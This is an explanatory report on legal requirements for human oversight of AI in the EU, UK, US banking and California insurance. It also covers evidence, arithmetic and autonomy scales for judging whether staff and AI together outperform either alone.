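These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

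If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk duties do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could apparently buy the scan software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the supplier first sold the same design in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

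The amending law also lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so a device maker might follow medical-device law when designing oversight, while the AI Act would still require the hospital to find and support a competent overseer.

Article 4, on the "AI literacy" of staff, already applies. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had enough of it. Since the amendment, they have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital might comply by running a training course without measuring its effect. The amendment did not weaken Article 26's requirement for "necessary competence", so the same course may not be enough for the overseer in 2028.

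### Drug factories and the operator's own performance

Medicine manufacturers in the EU follow Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), a set of rules for how factories make and check drugs. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reported that the EU and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI in July 2025. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would apply where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

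In a factory, a model might examine photographs of glass vials for cracks while an operator decides which vials to reject. If the factory tested the model less thoroughly because the operator makes the decision, the draft would require the factory to include her responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, keep records of her reviews, and monitor her training and the consistency of her performance "like any other manual process". For a critical process with a lightly tested model, she might have to check every output.

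Unlike Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, the draft annex explicitly requires a factory to measure how well the operator oversees the model. This allows for the fact that a person's checking can vary in quality and get worse. However, the requirement applies only when the factory has cut back on testing the model. A factory with a fully tested model could skip the measurement and never learn how the operator responds to the model's mistakes.

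Under the draft, a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how well the old process performed. A hospital following the same principle would measure its radiologist's unaided accuracy before buying a model.

Under the draft, factories should not use generative AI in critical steps, even if a person checks each output. In less critical work, a qualified person would always be responsible for making sure that the output is suitable. The EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, told industry representatives that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban and held a workshop with outside experts in June and July. According to an interview in Cell & Gene (2026), the choice is whether to assess models by their impact on the product instead of by type. The agency expected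 to publish a final text by the end of 2026, but IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a draft.

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

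An organisation can't escape the rule by adding a token human. In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse a customer. A clerk at the lender who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take the scoring outside Article 22. (The Commission proposed a rewording of the article in November 2025, so an organisation should check which text applies when it plans the work.)

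The UK has moved in a different direction. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may take many such decisions if they tell the people concerned and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that strict limits remain for especially sensitive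 data. These would cover a patient's lung scan.

The Act doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal publisher's article, describes a two-part test in which a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

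In a hypothetical case, a lender's software rejects loan applications and sends the letters. A loan officer reviews any complaints and can reverse the result. Because she acts only after the letters are sent, the rejections are solely automated and the lender owes each applicant the safeguards. If she reads each application before the letter goes out, her involvement is probably meaningful, but this is much less clear if she has to get through 300 an hour.

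UK law thus gives the lender a reason to claim that the officer's involvement is meaningful, because the claim frees it from the safeguards. Under the AI Act, a deployer gains no such exemption, because oversight is required in addition to its other duties.

### Bank guidance on challenging the model

US bank supervisors have long been concerned with "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three federal agencies had replaced the guidance they had used since 2011, on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew separate documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks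 with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance emphasises clear accountability, independent challenge, oversight of outside suppliers, and documentation throughout a model's life, according to a summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Independent challenge means that competent people who did not build the model question its assumptions and results. Because they examine the model as a whole, they can find a pattern that no loan officer would see from her own cases, such as a score that has become less accurate for one type of borrower. But they would not notice that the score is wrong for an individual applicant.

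RegAlert writes that the agencies "require" these practices, which is too strong. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies, said that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors would still object if poor risk management led to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

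According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance also excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. It therefore doesn't cover a compliance analyst whose bank gives her an AI agent to investigate suspicious payments. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about such systems, so guidance may follow.

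From December 2027, an EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers will be able to meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of financial law, but it will still need to appoint competent people to oversee the system.

### A clinician must decide an insurance denial

California restricts who may make certain health insurance decisions. In "utilisation review", health insurers decide whether the care a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025.

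California already had the rule about licensed clinicians before SB 1120, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. SB 1120 added rules for the software that insurers had begun to use in these reviews. The software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the insurer must ensure that the software uses specified information and applies it fairly. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, also lists disclosure and audit requirements.

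The restriction on who may decide applies to denials and changes, so insurers can still automate approvals. This makes sense as protection for patients, who can be left without treatment by a wrong denial, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

A licence does not guarantee a careful review, however. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 480 denials and one doctor goes through them in an eight-hour shift. She has a minute for each, and the statute sets no minimum time. Every denial will still carry a competent physician's signature. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, but a prosecutor would need more than the signatures to show that the doctor hadn't really reviewed the cases.

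### The rules side by side

| Rules and status in late 2026 | Who must decide | Competence | Power to override | Record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No general rule; the deployer appoints an overseer, and two people confirm remote biometric matches | Necessary competence, training and support | Disregard, reverse or stop | Automatic logs for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
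| EU Annex 22 (draft) | The operator, where the model only advises | Adequate qualifications; performance monitored if the factory tested the model less | Not spelled out | Records of human review, again where testing was reduced | None of its own; inspectors enforce the underlying law |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | A person, unless an exception applies | Enough to change the decision, under the guidelines | Authority to change the decision | General duty to show compliance | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
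| UK Articles 22A to 22D (in force) | A person or, with safeguards, the software | Not defined in the Act | Authority to change the outcome before it takes effect, if the involvement is to count | General duty to show compliance | Enforcement by the ICO, including fines |
| US bank guidance (current, not enforceable) | No rule for individual cases | Enough to challenge the model independently | Not set for individual cases | Documentation throughout the model's life | None for departing from the guidance alone |
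| California SB 1120 (since January 2025) | A licensed clinician, for denials and changes | Competent in the specific clinical issues | Complete, since the clinician decides | Disclosure and audit requirements | A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |

### Whether people can do what the law asks

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks many such rules do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He compared what the policies require of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. They accept wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and are poor at telling which is which.

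Green's next and more troubling point is that an overseer who can't catch the errors makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can then justify adopting an algorithm by saying that a human has the last word, when it would otherwise have had to defend the algorithm itself. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. The studies of AI-induced human responsibility also suggest this.

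Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned form of oversight works. The public should then have a chance to review the agency's case and reject it. Green doesn't propose removing people from these decisions.

His criticism applies most directly to rules that mainly specify who decides. The doctor with 480 denials meets California's licensing condition, but her signature makes the insurer's software look better supervised than it is. The criticism applies less to the draft Annex 22, at least while the draft bars generative AI from critical steps regardless of the checks a factory offers.

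Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that people often fail because of the conditions they work in. A radiologist who sees the outlines first and has half a minute for each scan will miss errors that she might catch with more time and a better display. Articles 14 and 26 are aimed at those conditions. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. On this view, Green has shown only that it is useless to require a human overseer and nothing more.

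The disagreement is about how much better people get when their conditions improve, and the law can't settle that by listing the conditions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional body for privacy specialists, warns deployers that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, her authority, what should trigger an intervention, where she can escalate a case, and what happened. That is much better than a chart, but a hospital could have all five and still have a radiologist who misses most of the software's mistakes.

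Regulators could ask for results instead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Suppose the invented hospital slips 50 scans that the software has misread into the radiologist's normal list, and she corrects 15. It then doubles her time for each scan, and she corrects 35 in a comparable set. The defenders would be right about that hospital, but Green would be right if she still corrected only 16.

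The recent evidence mostly supports Green, though it tests only part of his argument. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment. Many relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. An ICO draft impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. The employers failed to arrange proper oversight, so the findings are little help in judging how well a trained recruiter with enough time would oversee the tools.

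There is no record of enforcement under Articles 14 and 26 yet, because the earliest duties begin in December 2027. An organisation planning its team now would do well to accept Green's burden of proof whichever side is right, since the defenders' case also depends on showing that the overseer catches errors.

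## Judging whether staff and AI together will beat either alone

Green asks for an overseer who catches errors, but the organisation also needs to know whether the person and the AI system get better results together than either would alone. In experiments, people working with an AI system have on average done better than people alone (augmentation), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Synergy, where the team does better than both, is much harder to achieve than augmentation.

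A hospital can't predict from that average how well its own radiologist and software will perform together. But it can test them and use simple arithmetic to work out what the radiologist would have to get right for the team to beat either alone.

### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many tested several arrangements, which gave 370 comparisons in total. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64).

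The g here is Hedges' g, which lets researchers compare results measured on different scales. They divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, then correct slightly for small samples. In an invented example, doctors working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.5 in favour of working with AI would mean they average about 75 with it.

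The same researchers have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the numbers, and the system updates the results as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, the agents had gone through 15,495 records and kept 420 peer-reviewed papers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
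| Team against people alone (augmentation) | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Team against the better member (synergy) | g = -0.23, from 370 effect sizes | g = -0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is a largely independent check on the first. Their confidence intervals overlap and they covered different AI systems and tasks, so the change from -0.23 to -0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The newer synergy figure also comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.

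The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. The 2026 synergy figure stays negative without eight outlying experiments, though it shrinks to -0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a "sanity check". An AI model from a different family rechecked samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong numbers.

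The synergy comparison is also slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI system are equally good, the higher of their two measured scores is probably partly due to luck, and the team has to beat that score. This matters less when one is much better than the other.

### Why teams differ so much

The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. For synergy, it was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one, so some arrangements do much better than the average and others much worse.

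The clearest pattern in the 2024 analysis concerns which member is stronger. Teams showed synergy when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI system when it was better than the people (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
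| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, the radiologist at the invented hospital is less likely to improve on the software's results, because the software was better at both finding cancers and clearing healthy scans.

The type of task mattered too. When teams chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = -0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Many regulated decisions are choices between fixed options, such as whether to call a patient back or deny a claim.

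In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and the AI system handled different parts of the work, and showed more augmentation when the system explained its answers. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

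These experiments resemble expert work only in part. In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. The radiologist works the same way, though the tasks may differ. Many participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and in the 2026 analysis they benefited less from AI than other participants did. A radiologist has years of training, uses the same software for months, and sees far more healthy scans than cancers. Pooled results also put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, although a hospital would not give them equal weight. The average is a reason for the hospital to test for synergy before claiming it, but the hospital should not treat it as a forecast of its own result.

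### How many disagreements the radiologist must settle correctly

Suppose the invented hospital gives its radiologist and her software 1,000 new scans, each with a yes-or-no answer. She is right on 850 and the software on 900. Their errors are independent, meaning that she is just as likely to be wrong on a scan the software gets wrong as on any other.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
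| Radiologist right | 765 | 85 |
| Radiologist wrong | 135 | 15 |

If she keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, the team gets 765 scans right and 15 wrong. They disagree on the other 220, and because each scan has only two possible answers, one of them is right every time. She must settle more than 135 of these disagreements correctly, or just over 61%, for the team to beat the software's 900.

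That threshold is the share of disagreements in which the software is right. She could reach 61% by always siding with the software, so the team shows synergy only if she does better than that.

To beat her own 850, she has to settle only 86 of the 220 disagreements correctly, or 39%. Tossing a coin would settle about 110 correctly and bring the team to 875, which would count as augmentation even though she had used no judgement in any of the disagreements. This helps explain why augmentation is so much more common than synergy, especially when the AI system is the stronger member.

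Now suppose the two tend to make the same mistakes. She still gets 850 right and the software 900, but both are wrong on 80 scans instead of 15.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 830 | 20 |
| Radiologist wrong | 70 | 80 |

They disagree on only 90 scans, and the software is right on 70 of those, so the threshold rises to 78%. She can improve on the software only on the 20 scans where it is wrong and she is right. Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, the team would get 920 scans right, compared with 985 when the errors were independent.

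In general, let *h* be the share of cases the person gets right, *a* the share the AI system gets right, and *b* the share both get wrong. The team beats the AI system if the person settles more than this share of disagreements correctly:

(1 − *h* − *b*) / (2 − *h* − *a* − 2*b*)

This has a practical consequence for buying software. Suppose a rival product is right on only 880 of the 1,000 scans, but its errors are independent of the radiologist's. To get more than 900 right with it, she would have to settle about 65% of disagreements correctly. With the more accurate product that shares her mistakes, she would need 78%. The less accurate product could therefore make the better team. (The disagreements might be harder to settle with one product than with the other, so the hospital would have to test both.)

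The arithmetic counts all errors equally. If a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm, the hospital should make separate tables for patients with and without cancer and combine them using the weight *w* it fixed before the test.

### What the formal papers prove

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this result. If the final decision always follows the shared answer when the two agree, the team shows synergy exactly when both of these conditions hold:

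- The person rightly overrules the AI system more often than she wrongly overrules it.
- She rightly gives up her own answer for the AI system's more often than she wrongly gives it up.

The proof assumes that the task has two possible answers. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, or anything about how the person or the AI system reaches an answer. To check the conditions, a hospital needs to know the true answer and to have recorded each member's answer before the final decision. The result is certain because it is arithmetic on past decisions, so it can show whether the person's choices helped but can't predict whether future choices will.

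Campagner and colleagues then applied the conditions to seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI system. Three showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI system alone. The AI system was more accurate in the other four, which showed no synergy. This pattern matches the 2024 meta-analysis, but seven studies are too few to confirm it.

In one of the four, radiologists read MRI scans of knees. Alone, the radiologists were right in 76% of cases and the simulated AI system in 80%. After seeing the AI's answer, the radiologists were right in 77%. They overruled it correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. In 507 cases, only the radiologist or only the AI was right. The radiologists settled 49% of these correctly, but they needed to settle more than 56% correctly to beat the AI alone.

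Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. Their counts better fit the explanation that clinicians overruled the AI system too often, and on the wrong cases. In all four failures, clinicians who were wrong kept their own answer more often than they switched to the AI system's correct one. The knee radiologists kept their wrong answer 238 times and switched 46 times.

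To decide which cases to overrule, a person could use a rule that combines their answer with the AI's according to how confident each is. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study such rules in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* These rules work only if members are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The paper's main theorem is that once the two members' errors are correlated strongly enough, no such rule can beat the better member. The reasoning is that when members tend to be wrong on the same cases, their disagreements tend to be on cases where neither has much evidence, so their confidence doesn't reveal who is right.

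The theorem assumes that the evidence behind each member's confidence follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both. It also doesn't cover discussions in which the two arrive at a new answer. The general point is useful, but a hospital should not use the paper's formula for the critical correlation. Guo and colleagues derive it for members who do little better than guessing, yet they illustrate it with members who are right 80% of the time. For the invented radiologist and software, the formula gives about 4.8, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

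People also misjudge how much an AI system's answer adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own estimate with the AI system's but ignores the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is weak, the advice always makes her more accurate, and the team beats both members unless the AI system is so precise that she should leave the task to it. If the correlation is stronger, the AI system also has to be precise enough to make up for her ignoring it. Beyond a certain point, the team can't beat both members, however precise the AI system is. The model covers numerical estimates made by someone who otherwise weighs evidence perfectly, so its exact thresholds don't carry over to a doctor choosing between two answers.

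Real AI systems may not meet such conditions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions on how human and AI errors relate, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on several sets of forecasting questions. Prompts meant to make the models err on different questions from people had little effect. An organisation therefore can't assume that an AI system makes different mistakes from its staff just because it works differently.

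### Trials of clinicians with language models

Doctors using a language model have often done better than doctors without one, but in most studies that also tested the model alone, it scored higher than both groups.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group answered alone, then showed the model their answers and received a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

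*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, compared doctors who had access to a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. All 58 had learned to use a language model. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned doctors to diagnose rare diseases with either internet search alone or search and a specialised model, and 76 doctors finished.

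In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, then saw the model's answer and its sources and could change their own answers. The study was not randomised.

| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (model first) or 82% (doctor first) | 87% or 90% |
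| *The impact of large language models* | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Chen and colleagues | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not a group in the trial |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much. All four show augmentation, and none shows synergy.

The trial by Everett and colleagues provides weaker evidence for both comparisons than the table suggests. The 75% for doctors alone comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model second, not from a separate randomised group. The figure for the model alone comes from 30 sampled responses and is 90% in the paper's abstract but 87% in its results. The difference between the teams and the model was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish which was better.

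It also shows how easily the model's errors can become correlated with the doctor's. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers sometimes influenced its analysis. A hospital that wants an independent opinion from a model should withhold the doctor's answer until the model has finished.

The same disagreement calculation can be applied to the skin disease study. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model was right on 644 of 736 decisions. The doctor and the model disagreed, with one of them right, on 219 decisions, and the model was right on 171 of those. To match the model, the doctors therefore had to settle more than 78% of these disagreements correctly, but they settled 64% correctly. They also gave wrong final answers on six decisions where both had been right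 at first. Because every doctor answered alone before seeing the model's answer, some of the improvement over their initial 70.8% accuracy may have come from thinking about the question twice.

In the rare disease trial, doctors reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses when they used the model and 27.1% when they didn't. If doctors are about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, their confidence is little help in deciding which answer to accept.

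Giving staff access to a model doesn't guarantee that they will perform better. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Later trials have had better results, which may be partly due to training or better-designed collaboration, but the trials differ in too many ways to tell.

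More accurate models will also make synergy harder. If the invented software improved from 90% to 97% and its errors stayed independent of the radiologist's, she would have to settle more than 85% of their disagreements correctly for the two together to be more accurate than the software alone. All of these studies used prepared cases or exam questions, so none measured the effect on patients.

### When the law requires a person to decide

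Synergy is arguably the wrong standard for much regulated work. California doesn't allow software to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer there can't leave those denials to software alone, however accurate it is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation.

Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 requests for treatment, and its doctor alone decides 880 correctly, the software alone 930, and the two together 910. For denials, the insurer has to choose between the doctor alone and the doctor with the software. Rejecting the team because it does worse than the software alone would leave more patients with wrong decisions, since the team still does better than the doctor.

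The objection is right about which arrangement to choose, but the software's own score is still relevant. If the doctor always kept answers she and the software shared, the gap of 20 means she overruled it wrongly 20 more times than rightly. The insurer can examine those cases and change what she sees or how much time she has.

Augmentation is also too weak a standard on its own here. The law requires a doctor because of her judgement, but a doctor who tossed a coin whenever she disagreed with better software would still show augmentation, because she would do better than she does alone. Comparing the team with the software alone shows whether she does more good than harm when she overrules it.

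The objection also applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to. California's rule excludes approvals, and neither UK law nor the EU's AI Act generally requires a person to make each decision. Where the software may lawfully decide alone, an organisation that adds a person without achieving synergy needs another reason to involve that person, such as accountability or an applicant's wish to be heard.

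In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) go further and argue that synergy, where a team outperforms both the person and the AI alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable team, regardless of what the law requires. A person who always follows a perfect AI system will be reliable but cannot outperform it. A team that is right 60% of the time shows synergy if the person and the AI are each right only 55% of the time, but no hospital should use it. An overall gain can also hide worse results for one group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence of reliability, alongside proper validation, trained staff, monitoring and clear accountability.

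They also want researchers to report the drawbacks that come with a gain. In a trial with 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with the opposite result, in which an EU-certified language model saved doctors time without making them more accurate. That would be a failure if measured by synergy in accuracy, although a clinic with a long waiting list might reasonably want the model.

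Where a person must decide, the insurer or hospital should require the team to beat the person alone and to reach a minimum sensitivity and specificity set in advance. It should still test the AI system alone, and count how often staff overrule it rightly and how often wrongly.

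## Setting the level of autonomy for each function

A hospital that has compared the accuracy of its radiologist, her software and the two together still has to decide how much the software may do without her. This is the software's level of autonomy. The hospital could let the software book follow-up scans by itself or require the radiologist to approve each booking, and the accuracy figures for reading scans would be the same either way. An organisation needs to set a level for each function, because software that can safely collect a patient's old scans may be unfit to decide on a biopsy.

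Researchers and regulators have written many scales of autonomy, for purposes as different as designing robots, certifying aircraft and billing for medical care. These scales help an organisation describe an arrangement precisely, but it needs a separate procedure to decide which arrangement to use.

### What the main scales measure

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of how people and computers could share control of underwater robots. In simplified wording, their ten levels are:

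1. The person makes every decision.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
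8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

At the first four levels, as in the lower half of the FDA's activity axis, the person still acts herself, and the levels differ in how much the computer steers her. The biggest change for regulated work comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until the person responds, so a radiologist who is called away only delays a booking, whereas at level 6 her silence counts as consent and the booking goes ahead.

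However, a single level for a whole job is too coarse. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a separate level for each of four functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which builds on their work, summarises the functions as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing the action. A system can have a high level of autonomy for the first function and a low level for the third. The hypothetical hospital's software might fetch every earlier scan automatically and have no part in choosing the treatment.

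Car makers use J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. The important differences between levels are who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

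The American Medical Association classifies software by the work it does for a doctor, so that billing codes describe services consistently. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it, and augmentative software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time. The radiologist's software is assistive when it outlines a spot and augmentative when it scores the scan. ("Augmentative" here describes the software's output, and doesn't mean that the doctor performs better with it.)

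These scales mostly assume that a person has already defined the task, but an AI agent may also split up tasks or start new ones. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it up, to start new tasks, and to change who takes part and how the work flows. The model is a proposal for software teams, illustrated with one existing tool, but the distinction is useful elsewhere. For example, a bank that approves every report an agent writes might not notice that the agent has started investigating a customer's relatives.

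### Human-AI teaming as a class of aircraft system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines human-AI teaming as a class of AI system. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, divides systems into six levels. "Authority" here means the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
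|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering or analysing information | Full | Predicting or organising information for a pilot |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot can amend |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically while the user directs it and can cross-check every decision | Full | Landing the aircraft, unless the pilot decides to go around |
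| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and can reallocate tasks as work proceeds | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Drones in a fleet that one operator supervises |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

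EASA reserves "teaming" for Level 2, where the system can act. By that standard the radiologist and her software are not a team, because outlining a spot belongs to Level 1A and recommending a recall would belong to Level 1B. The boundary is a little blurred, because EASA writes in one passage that the user carries out all actions at Level 1 and in another that a Level 1 system may carry out some of them automatically.

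EASA gives each system a single, fixed level, which is the highest it can reach. It tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and warns them against dividing a system into small functions, because functions that nobody was meant to supervise could raise the level. A single level suits EASA, which uses it to decide how much evidence an applicant must provide. An operating model needs a level for each function, so that staff know what to do at each step. EASA also considers the danger of a failure separately from the level. At first it will not accept machine-learning components in the two most critical classes of airborne equipment, whatever their level of autonomy.

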